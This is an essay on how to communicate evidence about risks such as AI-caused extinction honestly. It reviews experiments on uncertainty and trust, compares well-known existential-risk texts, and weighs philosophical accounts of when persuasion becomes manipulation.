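A company's lawyer can describe a drug calmly but without balance, mentioning only the trials that went well. A columnist can weigh both sides of a policy fairly and then urge readers to vote for it. A visibly upset doctor can still explain a dying patient's options fairly and leave the choice to the patient.

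Material meant to inform can still be unbalanced. Doctors give patients "decision aids" to help them choose a treatment for themselves. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 30 patients' stories from such aids, about 70% of which portrayed only satisfaction.

### Five rules for communicating evidence

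In 2020 Michael Blastland, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues published five rules in *Nature* for people whose job is to inform, such as doctors, civil servants and statisticians. *Evidence Communication Rules for Policy (ECR-P) critical appraisal tool* (Danopoulos, Aston and colleagues, 2025) turned them into a checklist for policy advice and explained the thinking behind each rule.

1. **Inform, not persuade.** Audiences judge a speaker's intentions as well as expertise, and anyone who is trying to persuade has a reason to leave out whatever weakens the case. Speakers should therefore state their aims and the limits of their evidence, and avoid emotive language.
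2. **Offer balance, not false balance.** People can't weigh a choice if they have heard only its benefits or only its costs. But giving both sides equal space misleads them when the evidence is unequal. In one experiment, people read that 75% of patients benefit from a heart operation. They chose the operation less often after reading one success story and one failure than after reading three successes and one failure, which matched the true rate.
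3. **Disclose uncertainties.** People who don't know how uncertain a claim is may rely on it too much. Danopoulos and colleagues suggest stating what is known, what isn't, how research could find out and what people can do in the meantime to be on the safe side.
4. **State the quality of the evidence.** A precise figure can come from poor data. An estimate of extinction risk may be one person's judgement, and readers should know that.
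5. **Inoculate against misinformation.** It is easier to prevent a misunderstanding than to remove it, so speakers should anticipate the likely ones. Someone writing about AI could explain at the start that a system doesn't have to hate people to harm them.

The first rule is less strict about emotion than it sounds. Danopoulos and colleagues define emotive language as wording that tries to arouse an undue emotion with unsubstantiated statements. The rule therefore allows a well-supported statement that many people may die, even though it will frighten readers however flatly it is worded.

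The rules are meant to make speakers trustworthy, but people sometimes distrust honest experts and trust frauds. The writing guide *be clear be trustworthy*, from the mathematics magazine Plus, advises speakers to concentrate on deserving trust. Still, many experts fear they will lose their audience if they admit doubts, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether this happens.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

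Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first experiment, some participants read only that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, a third group read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that it could be somewhat higher or lower. The results were much the same for other participants, who read about the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature.

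The table pools the four experiments and compares each kind of text with one that mentioned no uncertainty.

| How the text expressed uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a range | −0.15 SD | −0.03 SD |
| In vague words | −0.55 SD | −0.21 SD |

Readers who learn that a figure could be wrong by 70,000 should trust it somewhat less. Only the vague wording made people noticeably more suspicious of the source. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range shows some precision, which makes admitting uncertainty look less like incompetence. They also put a range into a live BBC News article about unemployment. Among the 1,531 readers who answered their questions, those who saw the range trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as those who didn't.

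Adding the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain. Halving or doubling the width of a range also hardly changed how uncertain people thought the number was. That could be a serious problem for existential risk, where one expert may mean "between 5% and 15%" and another "between 1% and 50%".

Unlike unemployment figures, warnings of extinction are about the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) tested whether stating uncertainty reduces trust in forecasts as well as in figures about the past. In May 2020, 2,309 British adults read the average number of daily deaths from COVID-19, either for the past week or as a forecast for the next one. The forecast was 591, with a range from 371 to 1,081. Adding the range did not significantly reduce trust in the number or its source in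 either case. Describing the uncertainty in vague words again reduced trust in the number.

Unlike forecasts for next week, forecasts of extinction don't come from models that have worked before. Much of the uncertainty about extinction also takes the form of disagreement among experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects on credibility and belief came from texts that portrayed scientists as disagreeing. Such texts never had a positive effect, while error ranges and probabilities had positive effects or no effect.

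Later meta-analyses make the contrast less sharp. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that expert disagreement made attitudes slightly less favourable (−0.12 SD), but so did technical uncertainty (−0.15 SD), and neither affected credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Only seven studies had no major design flaws, but those seven also showed no overall effect. A speaker who reports that AI researchers disagree may therefore convince slightly fewer people, but is unlikely to look dishonest.

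People can react in opposite ways even when the average effect is zero. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies, between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of the opposite.

Whether admitting uncertainty increases trust may depend on what people already believe. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked 600 Americans how safe they thought COVID-19 vaccines were. Each then read either that the vaccines were linked to a form of facial paralysis or that they weren't, with or without a statement that this was uncertain. Admitting uncertainty made people trust the evidence more when it contradicted their beliefs and less when it agreed with them. A second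 experiment, with 1,001 people and evidence about extreme weather, showed the same pattern.

If this holds for AI, hedging a warning will make sceptics trust it more and people who are already worried trust it less. Campaigners who show a draft only to their colleagues may then hear objections to hedges that would help win over the sceptics they hope to reach.

Admitting uncertainty can also help later. In Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues' *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022), people read an announcement about how well a vaccine worked and then learned that it worked less well than they had been told. Trust in the government's representative fell less among those whose first announcement had admitted uncertainty. The publishers of *AI 2027* had longer timelines than their title suggested, and a range of years in the title might have prevented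 some of the headlines about a delayed apocalypse. But a campaign repeats its warnings for years, and Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, know of no research on whether repeated admissions of uncertainty reduce trust.

### Balanced texts against persuasive ones

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, tested all five rules together by rewriting real official texts to follow them. The first text was a page from Britain's National Health Service that encouraged people to get a COVID-19 vaccine and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced version presented vaccination as a personal choice and added trial results, the frequency of side effects and what was still unknown. It was also almost twice as long, at 542 words instead of 289.

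Among the 1,959 unvaccinated adults who read one of these texts, average trust was about the same for both. But people who had doubted the vaccines beforehand trusted the balanced version more, felt less angry while reading it and thought of fewer objections. The roughly 14% who were most enthusiastic about vaccines trusted the persuasive version slightly more. Intentions to get vaccinated didn't differ between the two versions.

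In the second experiment, 1,034 people read similar-length versions of a government case for building a nuclear power station. This time readers trusted the balanced text more overall, by 0.17 SD for the information and 0.20 SD for the people who produced it. Yet readers of the persuasive text were more supportive of the power station.

Everyone in the experiment was given a text, so the persuasive version may have raised support, the balanced version may have lowered it, or both. The result therefore doesn't prove to a campaigner that one-sided messages work. Lower support isn't a failure for someone who only wants to inform, because a reader who learns the drawbacks of a power station may reasonably like it less.

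Both persuasive texts promoted something, and nobody in these experiments read a warning. The experiments therefore don't show whether people who doubt that AI is dangerous would also prefer a balanced account of the danger. Kerr and colleagues also point out that a text could give all the information the rules require and still recommend a decision. They didn't test such a text, but it may be the kind an honest campaigner would most want to write.

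People also don't always recognise transparency. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 763 people saw several versions of a vaccine message and chose the one they found most trustworthy. The version that stated benefits and harms in full got 28.3% of the choices, while one that mentioned only the benefit, in the form that makes it look largest, got 29.0%.

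### A story written only to inform

If stories hold people's attention, a writer might use one to explain a risk without pushing readers towards a conclusion. Freeman and colleagues tried to write such a story about BenoZenad, an invented drug for an invented disease. Half of their 1,309 British participants read the facts as a bulleted list. The others read the same facts in a journalist's account of researching the drug for a friend with the disease. The story described how the journalist found the facts and didn't say what anyone should decide.

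The story did some of what the researchers wanted. Readers found it slightly more engaging than the list (0.12 SD) and answered an average of 5.80 out of ten memory questions correctly, compared with 5.55 for those who read the list. Both groups understood the material equally well when they had the text in front of them.

But the two texts led to different decisions. When asked to rate from 0 to 100 whether they would license the drug, readers of the list averaged 63.1 and readers of the story 58.4, a difference of 0.18 SD. Neither group felt pushed. On a 100-point index of how persuasive the text seemed, the list scored 39.7 and the story 38.5. That difference wasn't significant, but a further test didn't establish that the two scores were practically the same.

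Story readers rated the drug's benefits the same as list readers did, but its risks higher. Freeman and colleagues suspect that a small difference in wording caused this. The list mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", and one participant wondered whether this meant that the drug had made people go blind. The story plainly described blindness as a side effect. But in the memory test, 34% of story readers said that nobody had reported blindness, compared with 28% of list readers, which counts against this explanation. The story may instead have made the risks feel more real, since readers also found its language more emotional.

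Whatever the cause, the researchers tried hard to make both texts neutral and tested drafts on more than 300 people, yet the choice of text still shifted the decision. Readers may not notice such a shift. The experiment also doesn't show which version was neutral, because an imaginary drug has no correct score. Anyone who needs a neutral account of AI risk would have to try several versions and check whether readers reach different conclusions.

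### Four texts on existential risk

Well-known writing on existential risk varies widely in tone. The table sorts four examples by the three meanings of "neutral".

| Text | Wording | Content | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, *The Precipice* (2020) | Earnest and measured | Weighs many risks and states uncertainty | To persuade |
| Statement on AI risk (2023) | Flat | One claim with no reasons | To persuade |
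| *International AI Safety Report*, second edition (2026) | Flat and technical | Sets out evidence and disagreements | To inform |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Blunt and urgent | Raises objections in order to answer them | To persuade |

Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, begins his book with "If all goes well, human history is just beginning." Readers learn what humanity could lose before they learn how that loss might happen. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. Some of his other estimates are surprisingly low for a book of warnings, such as one in a million for asteroids and comets. He adds that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI means about 3% to 30%. This follows the advice to state uncertainty in numbers,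 but the range is Ord's judgement, not a measurement. Critics such as the philosopher David Thorstad have mostly attacked the evidence behind the estimates rather than the tone.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the 2023 statement. Its single 22-word sentence places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It contains no alarming adjectives, probabilities or proposed laws, so people who disagreed about how likely extinction was or which laws were needed could all sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with hundreds of researchers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in a major speech that September. Hostile readers complained that it gave no reasons, and they suspected the executives' motives. The statement is calm, but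 its force comes from the signatures, so it gives readers who distrust the signatories no other reason to accept it.

The *International AI Safety Report* comes closest to following the five rules. More than 100 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, worked on the second edition, which recommends no particular policies. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It explains that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving in relevant areas, and that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. A minister could read this and decide either to act at once or to wait for more evidence.

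Yudkowsky and Soares leave no such choice. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Many chapters begin with a parable. In one, gods compete through the creatures they have made, and the god who backed the apes seems to be losing until very late in the game. In another, birdlike aliens feel sure that a proper nest must contain a prime number of stones, and discuss whether other intelligent species would agree. These intuition pumps are meant to make readers feel how suddenly an intelligent species can rise and how arbitrary its values may look from outside.

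The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers. David Shariatmadari in *The Guardian* found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* called it "tendentious and rambling" and thought it made no scientific case. Some criticism came from people who take the danger seriously. Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the argument less coherent than the pair's earlier work. The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the book but found its story of an AI takeover needlessly dramatic.

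Reviews are poor evidence of how tone affects ordinary readers. A reviewer who rejects the conclusion will probably dislike the parables too, and nobody knows how Becker would have reacted to the same argument written in the style of Bengio's report.

No experiment has compared these four texts. The survey at the Harvard event tested a talk based on the most alarming of them, without a control group. Sales and signatures can't show the effect of tone, because the texts also differ in length, authors, claims and audience. A useful experiment would present one argument about AI in a calm and an urgent version, with the same facts and probabilities, and measure belief and trust. A third version could keep the urgent wording but add the missing uncertainties, to separate the effect of tone from that of balance.

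### The case against calm

In 2022 the NASA climate scientist Peter Kalmus was arrested after chaining himself to a bank in Los Angeles, where he gave an emotional speech about decades of ignored warnings. Scientists who protest like this think speaking calmly misrepresents what they know. If someone calmly says that everybody may die and then goes back to work, listeners may conclude that the speaker doesn't believe it. In Latané and Darley's smoke experiments, most people did nothing when the others in the room looked unconcerned.

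Speakers also tone down what they say. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2024 that he put the existential threat from AI above 50%, but usually gave a figure of 10 to 20% to take account of colleagues who were less worried. Giving weight to other experts is sensible, but a listener who hears only the lower figure doesn't learn how worried Hinton is. Yudkowsky and Soares devote a chapter, "I Don't Want to Be Alarmist", to such reticence.

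The experiment that most closely tests whether a calm tone makes a speaker less credible gives this case only limited support. In *Narratives of hope and concern?*, Van Eck and van der Meer (2025) showed 882 Americans a blog post by an invented climate scientist, Professor Wilson. Depending on the version, Wilson was "extremely scared", confident or neutral about the future. Some versions gave statistics about heatwaves, and others described how the heat had closed Wilson's children's school.

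On average, tone made no significant difference to Wilson's credibility. But in the personal story, the neutral Wilson scored 4.70 out of 7 and the confident one 5.18, a gap of about 0.4 SD. The scared Wilson did not differ significantly from either. Perhaps people find it odd when a parent describes a child's school closing in the heat without showing any feeling. Van Eck and van der Meer conclude that scientists are most credible when their tone matches the form, with neutral wording for facts and emotion for stories. But they found no significant differences in credibility among the factual posts, so their results support only the advice about stories.

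Readers found the scared posts more intense, but the posts did not make them more worried about climate change or more willing to act. Saying "I am scared" also did Wilson no measurable harm, so the experiment gives speakers little reason to feign fear or to hide it. Saying so about AI may do more harm, because far more Americans have heard scientists worry about the climate than about AI causing human extinction.

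Calm texts also have to find readers, and people are more likely to stop reading a dull text on a phone than in an experiment. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) found that expressing uncertainty makes science posts spread less online. The balanced vaccine text was nearly twice as long as the persuasive one, and many people wouldn't have finished it outside an experiment.

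The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, in time for a summit of governments in Paris. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, but three months later he indicated that he had read the far more vivid *AI 2027*. One politician's reading is weak evidence, and officials may learn a dry report's findings from advisers who never mention the report.

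## When persuasion about catastrophe is honest

A vivid scenario may reach politicians who would never open a dry report, but it may still be unfair to its readers. Someone who later learns how a message persuaded them may feel grateful for the warning, or may feel used. Philosophers who study manipulation have tried to explain the difference.

### Three accounts of manipulation

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) compares several accounts of manipulation, which differ on whether a moving but accurate story counts as manipulative. In one such story, a charity helped free Mamtha's family from a sand mine.

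On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. Taken literally, this means the story isn't manipulative, because readers know what they have read and decide for themselves what to give. But it also means that guilt trips and nagging aren't manipulative, and most people would say they are. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation. That would include the story, because it arouses sympathy, along with graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to imagine yourself in another person's place.

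A second account, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Other philosophers think it is enough to hide the intention. On that view, Mamtha's story would be manipulative in a magazine article that the charity had secretly paid for, but not on a donation page. The weakness of this account is that it leaves out open pressure that can be manipulative, such as a teenager nagging for a phone.

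The third account treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty mental state, which may be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation or too much attention to something that hardly matters. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but rejects it. By this standard, even an accurate story can manipulate. The story of Mamtha's rescue, for example, could lead readers to believe falsely that a typical donation frees a family. A sentence about what donations usually achieve would correct that belief.

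Philosophers disagree about whether the mental state that manipulation produces must actually be faulty or whether the manipulator must think it is. A campaigner who sincerely overestimates the danger of AI, and frightens people accordingly, is a manipulator under the first view but only mistaken under the second.

The trickery account does not easily explain nagging and peer pressure, which may involve no false belief. It is still the most useful of the three for judging a message about extinction, because a writer can check a draft by asking whether it will leave readers with beliefs and fears that fit the evidence.

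### Informing people about urgent dangers

One way to avoid manipulating people is to stop trying to persuade them. Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, argued for this in a 2007 article on climate change, "Nonpersuasive Communication about Matters of Greatest Urgency". He wanted scientists to find out which choices people face, give them the facts that bear on those choices and let them decide. This applies even when the matter is urgent, because people who have to act soon need reliable facts and may stop listening to scientists who behave like lobbyists.

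This approach assumes that the public can handle uncertainty. *Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* cites research by Fischhoff and others as evidence that lay audiences understand scientific uncertainty when it is explained well. The approach is easiest to apply to private choices, such as whether to buy flood insurance. No private choice protects anybody from extinction, so the relevant decisions are mostly about which laws to support. The National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) also separates personal action from public debate, and treats informing and influencing as purposes that coexist.

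If both purposes are legitimate, the audience needs to know which one a message serves. Brown (2024), in *‘Sneaky’ Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, objects most to persuasion that looks like information. A common trick is to say that a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by 25% but carries a 0.1% risk of liver injury. The first figure is a share of the patient's existing risk, which may be tiny, and the second is a share of all patients. A leaflet on AI would do the same if it said that a law would halve the risk of extinction and cost 0.1% of national income.

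Brown thinks persuasion is less troubling when it's open, because people can allow for it, as they do with a used-car salesman. A speaker who doesn't know what an audience expects should assume it expects balance, because misleading people who trust you is worse than being candid with people who don't.

Scientists may lose less credibility than they fear by being open about trying to persuade. John Kotcher and colleagues tested statements by an invented climate scientist in a randomised survey of Americans. *Scientists can be advocates and maintain scientific credibility* (dana1981, 2017) reports that the scientist lost no credibility by calling for a "strong effort" against climate change, but did by calling for more nuclear power stations. In *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), the climate scientist Simon Donner warned colleagues not to treat the result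 as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

### Dahlstrom and Ho on stories

Stories make it harder to choose between informing and persuading, because they can convey a judgement without stating it. *Ethical Considerations of Using Narrative to Communicate Science* (Dahlstrom and Ho, 2012) suggests that communicators first ask whether a story is meant to help people understand an issue or to push them towards one side. A story meant to persuade becomes much less persuasive once readers notice that purpose, but a story meant to explain works equally well when they know its purpose. So a writer can test a story by asking whether it would still work if its first line stated its purpose.

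Fiction can sometimes give a more accurate idea of a danger than a true story. Nobody can yet tell a true story about living with the sea levels predicted for the future, so readers may understand the danger better from a story about an invented resident of a flooded town than from a true one about the scientist who predicted the flood. A true story can also mislead if readers take the worst case as typical. Someone may really have refused a vaccine and then caught polio, but most people who refuse the vaccine don't catch polio.

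Dahlstrom and Ho also ask whether scientists should tell stories at all. The public may expect scientists to keep to the evidence, so those who tell stories could lose credibility. But scientists who refuse leave storytelling to people with fewer scruples.

The political scientist Roger Pielke distinguishes between "tornado politics", where everyone wants to escape and needs only the facts, and "abortion politics", where people's values conflict and facts can't settle the matter. Persuasion is easier to defend in the first case. Extinction from AI fits neither very well, because almost everybody wants to survive, but people disagree about whether the danger is real and how much they should give up to protect themselves.

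Oxman, Fretheim and colleagues (2022), in *Health communication in and out of public health emergencies*, offer health authorities similar considerations. Persuasion is easier to justify when the risk is large and when one person's behaviour endangers others, and harder to justify when the evidence is uncertain. With extinction, the possible harm and the uncertainty are both extreme, so these considerations conflict. Oxman and colleagues also want authorities to be confident that most well-informed people would accept the reasons for persuading. Most AI researchers might support telling the public about the danger, but not telling it that disaster is nearly certain.

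### A duty to alarm

People who expect a catastrophe may think they are obliged to warn others, not just permitted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the philosopher Marcia Baron, who treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, that of being too ready to steer others. The opposite vice is holding back when people need advice or need to be stopped, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home.

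In *Being true to the science while true to one’s self*, staff of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, apply similar reasoning to climate change. They complain that scientists have kept to "the same reticent communication" while the danger has grown, and say they have deliberately begun to change their own tone.

The argument for such a duty is strong when the speaker knows something that listeners need and can't easily find out. A researcher who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will kill everyone shouldn't wait to be asked before mentioning it. But the duty is to share a belief, so it can't require the researcher to claim more than they believe. Saying "we are all going to die" when they think the chance is 20% doesn't fulfil it. The drunk guest is an easier case because no sober person disputes the danger. Informed people do disagree about AI, so a researcher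 who warns about it should add that others put the risk much lower.

### An invented victim

Suppose a campaigner invents Owen, a lorry driver who drowns after an AI program that has escaped its operators sends him over a closed bridge. Presenting Owen as real would be a lie and cheat anyone who donated because of him.

Dahlstrom and Ho's approach allows the story if Owen dies in a realistic way and the campaigner says he is invented. On the trickery account, though, saying he is invented isn't enough, because readers of "Murder at the Mall" changed their beliefs by about the same amount whether they thought the story was fact or fiction. So the campaigner should also say which parts of the story have already happened, which have happened only in tests and which are guesses.

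That should satisfy an ordinary reader of a campaign leaflet, and anyone who believes in a duty to alarm. Someone who follows Fischhoff would still object that the story leaves the reader thinking about Owen's death, with nothing to represent the other side. A public body that wants to inform people could add a second story, in which an inspector finds the fault and Owen gets home.

### A scenario without a probability

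A detailed scenario tends to seem likelier than it is because of the conjunction fallacy. If the writer gives no probability, readers have to guess one, and the writer can predict that they will guess too high. *Fostering trustworthy information* treats both hiding uncertainty and strategically magnifying it as irresponsible.

A writer who objects that any number would be a guess can still give a wide range, call it a guess, mention that others disagree, and say whether the range covers only this story or every path to extinction.

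How much of this is needed depends on the reader. People who buy a novel don't expect a forecast, so a short afterword may be enough. A minister who finds the same text in a briefing will take it as advice, and needs the figures beside the story and equally detailed scenarios in which things go well. Writers who believe they have a duty to alarm people have a further reason to give a number. The duty exists because they think the danger is likely, so a warning without a probability omits its main point.

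### An analogy with known faults

Some speakers compare AI's relation to people with people's relation to gorillas, knowing that developers design AI while gorillas did not design humans. If they leave out this difference because the audience won't notice, they come close to being manipulators as the philosopher Claudia Mills describes them, people who present reasons they know are bad as if they were good. The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter rule for democratic debate, that people should appeal only to reasons they accept themselves. A speaker may accept that intelligence gives one species power over another, but let listeners take the comparison to mean that AI will treat people as people treated gorillas.

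One or two more sentences would put this right.

> Unlike gorillas, who had no part in designing humans, we get to design AI, so the comparison only shows how much depends on getting the design right.

This takes a few seconds, and a radio audience should accept it. Experts and officials should also hear about the other differences, such as AI's dependence on people for electricity and repairs. Admitting a weakness may make the case less persuasive, but a listener who finds it later may wonder what else the speaker left out.

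### A message about jobs from someone who fears extinction

The hardest case is a campaigner who mainly wants to prevent extinction but talks to voters about unemployment because that works better. Every sentence may be true, and the campaigner may sincerely care about jobs, but the voters don't know the main reason this person is speaking to them. On the hidden-influence account, that can be enough to make the message manipulative. Dahlstrom and Ho quote a principle from American broadcasting regulation that "listeners are entitled to know by whom they are being persuaded".

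The trickery account leads to a narrower complaint. Voters are misled if they believe the proposed law was designed to save their jobs when it would only restrict a few very powerful systems, but not if the law would really protect their work. A campaigner can therefore make the message acceptable to workers by supporting a law that does what they want and saying something like "I also worry that AI could one day kill people, and that is the main reason I do this work."

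The advantage of talking about jobs is uncertain, though other campaigners may object to giving it up. Matthew Nisbet had earlier recommended framing science to suit its audience, but in *Sciences, Publics, Politics*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he describes a study in which presenting climate action as good for health or the economy did not change attitudes.

The duty to alarm the public about extinction gives the least support to a message that mentions only jobs, because that message leaves extinction out.

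### Do the stakes excuse exaggeration?

In 1989 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider said that scientists face a "double ethical bind". They have to mention all their doubts, but they also want to prevent a disaster, which requires media coverage. So, he said, they have to offer "scary scenarios" and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) records that he then said each scientist must find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and ended, "I hope that means being both."

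Opponents used Schneider's passage against climate scientists for years. An American Physical Society page shows a version with an inserted sentence, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider hadn't said. The first reader to comment at Crooked Timber thought that even the full original supported unethical behaviour. Schneider had damaged his own side just by discussing the temptation to exaggerate in public.

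The argument for exaggerating is that if it makes extinction even slightly less likely, it saves so many lives that a few false statements hardly matter. Philosophers use a similar case to argue that manipulation isn't always wrong. Most people think an interrogator would be justified in manipulating a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

The interrogator, however, knows that the bomb exists, is dealing with the person who planted it, and has already tried honest reasons without success. A campaigner's readers have done nothing wrong, most of them have never heard the honest argument, and they are the people who must decide what to do.

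The arithmetic is also less favourable than it looks. Let g be the amount by which exaggeration raises humanity's chance of survival by winning support, and l the amount by which it lowers that chance by discrediting the warning or producing bad laws. The expected number of lives saved is then

(g − l) × 8,000,000,000

If g exceeds l by one in a million, exaggeration saves 8,000 lives on average, and if l exceeds g by the same amount, 8,000 more people die on average. High stakes make it more important to know which is larger, but they don't show which one is. There is also little reason to assume that g is large. *A Psychological and Linguistic Analysis of “The 2024 State of the Climate Report”* describes two studies of an alarming scientific report in which attitudes and intentions were hard to shift, whatever form the message took.

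The argument would also justify exaggeration by anyone else who claims high stakes. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could say that each year of delay kills millions, and exaggerate the benefits for that reason. If campaigners routinely tripled their estimates, sensible listeners would learn to divide by three, and would hear an honest researcher's 9% as 3%. Brown argues more generally that communication depends on cooperation, and becomes impossible if enough people exploit it.

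### Does crying wolf lower the response?

If the fable of the boy who cried wolf is right, a campaign that exaggerates will lose its audience. The best evidence on this comes from weather warnings. In 2009 Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false alarm rates. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter asked residents of the Carolinas about two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier false alarms had little influence on who evacuated.

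An experiment published by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in 2015 helps explain why results differ. Participants decided each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when it had produced many more false alarms, but small differences in the false alarm rate hardly mattered. Telling them the probability of freezing made them follow the advice more and make better decisions.

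False alarms can reduce people's response to later warnings, though one or two may do little harm. Weather warnings regain some trust when people see storms arrive, but even an honest campaign about extinction can only accumulate apparent failures. Exaggeration, especially about dates, makes them add up faster. Stating a probability gives some protection, since "10% by 2035" isn't wrong if 2035 passes without a catastrophe. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* concludes that unwarranted certainty in vaccine announcements can also help at first but do damage later.

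### Readers who are already frightened

Exaggeration can also hurt the people who believe it. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues reported a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Fifty-nine per cent were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it were harming their daily lives. The survey can't show how much of this distress came from campaigns and how much from climate change itself. The film *The Day After* badly upset few of its viewers, so a single frightening message may do little harm. The people most at risk are probably those who already worry and read every new warning.

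A warning isn't unethical just because it distresses people. Doctors upset patients with accurate diagnoses, and on the trickery account fear is faulty only when it doesn't fit the situation. Oxman and colleagues want people to know how serious an emergency is, but warn that exaggeration can add needless fear, anger and anxiety. A campaigner can reduce the harm without understating the danger by stating its probability, saying what others are doing about it and not aiming the most graphic material at children.

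### Calm also steers

A flat, technical report can also mislead. If it describes the possible death of everyone in the same tone as a change in tax rules, some readers will think the danger is ordinary. They will then feel too little alarm, which is as much a mistake as feeling too much.

Understating a risk can also be a tactic. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, discusses the suggestion that scientists play down the worst cases because they think people act only when they have hope, and calls this a reverse double ethical bind. Such scientists would be managing the public's emotions as much as alarmists do, and their tactic would be harder to detect.

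Every tone influences readers, but that doesn't justify choosing whichever one works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job off the train just before the door closes. A writer can still try to leave readers about as worried as the evidence warrants, and test drafts to see whether that worked.

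### When a machine chooses the argument

AI systems can already be more persuasive than experts in conversation, and they can give each person a different argument. One voter might hear about jobs, another about children and a third about extinction. Every claim could be accurate, and still nobody would see the whole case. Journalists and opponents can't check a million private conversations the way they can check a leaflet.

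The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulators don't care whether their method shows people real reasons, so they need not intend to deceive. By that account, a campaign that instructs an AI system only to change as many minds as possible is manipulative, even if the system says nothing false. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed a right not to be manipulated, which would cover some uses of AI. Even without such a law, a campaign could tell people that they are talking to a machine, who runs it and what it is meant to achieve, and could publish its instructions.
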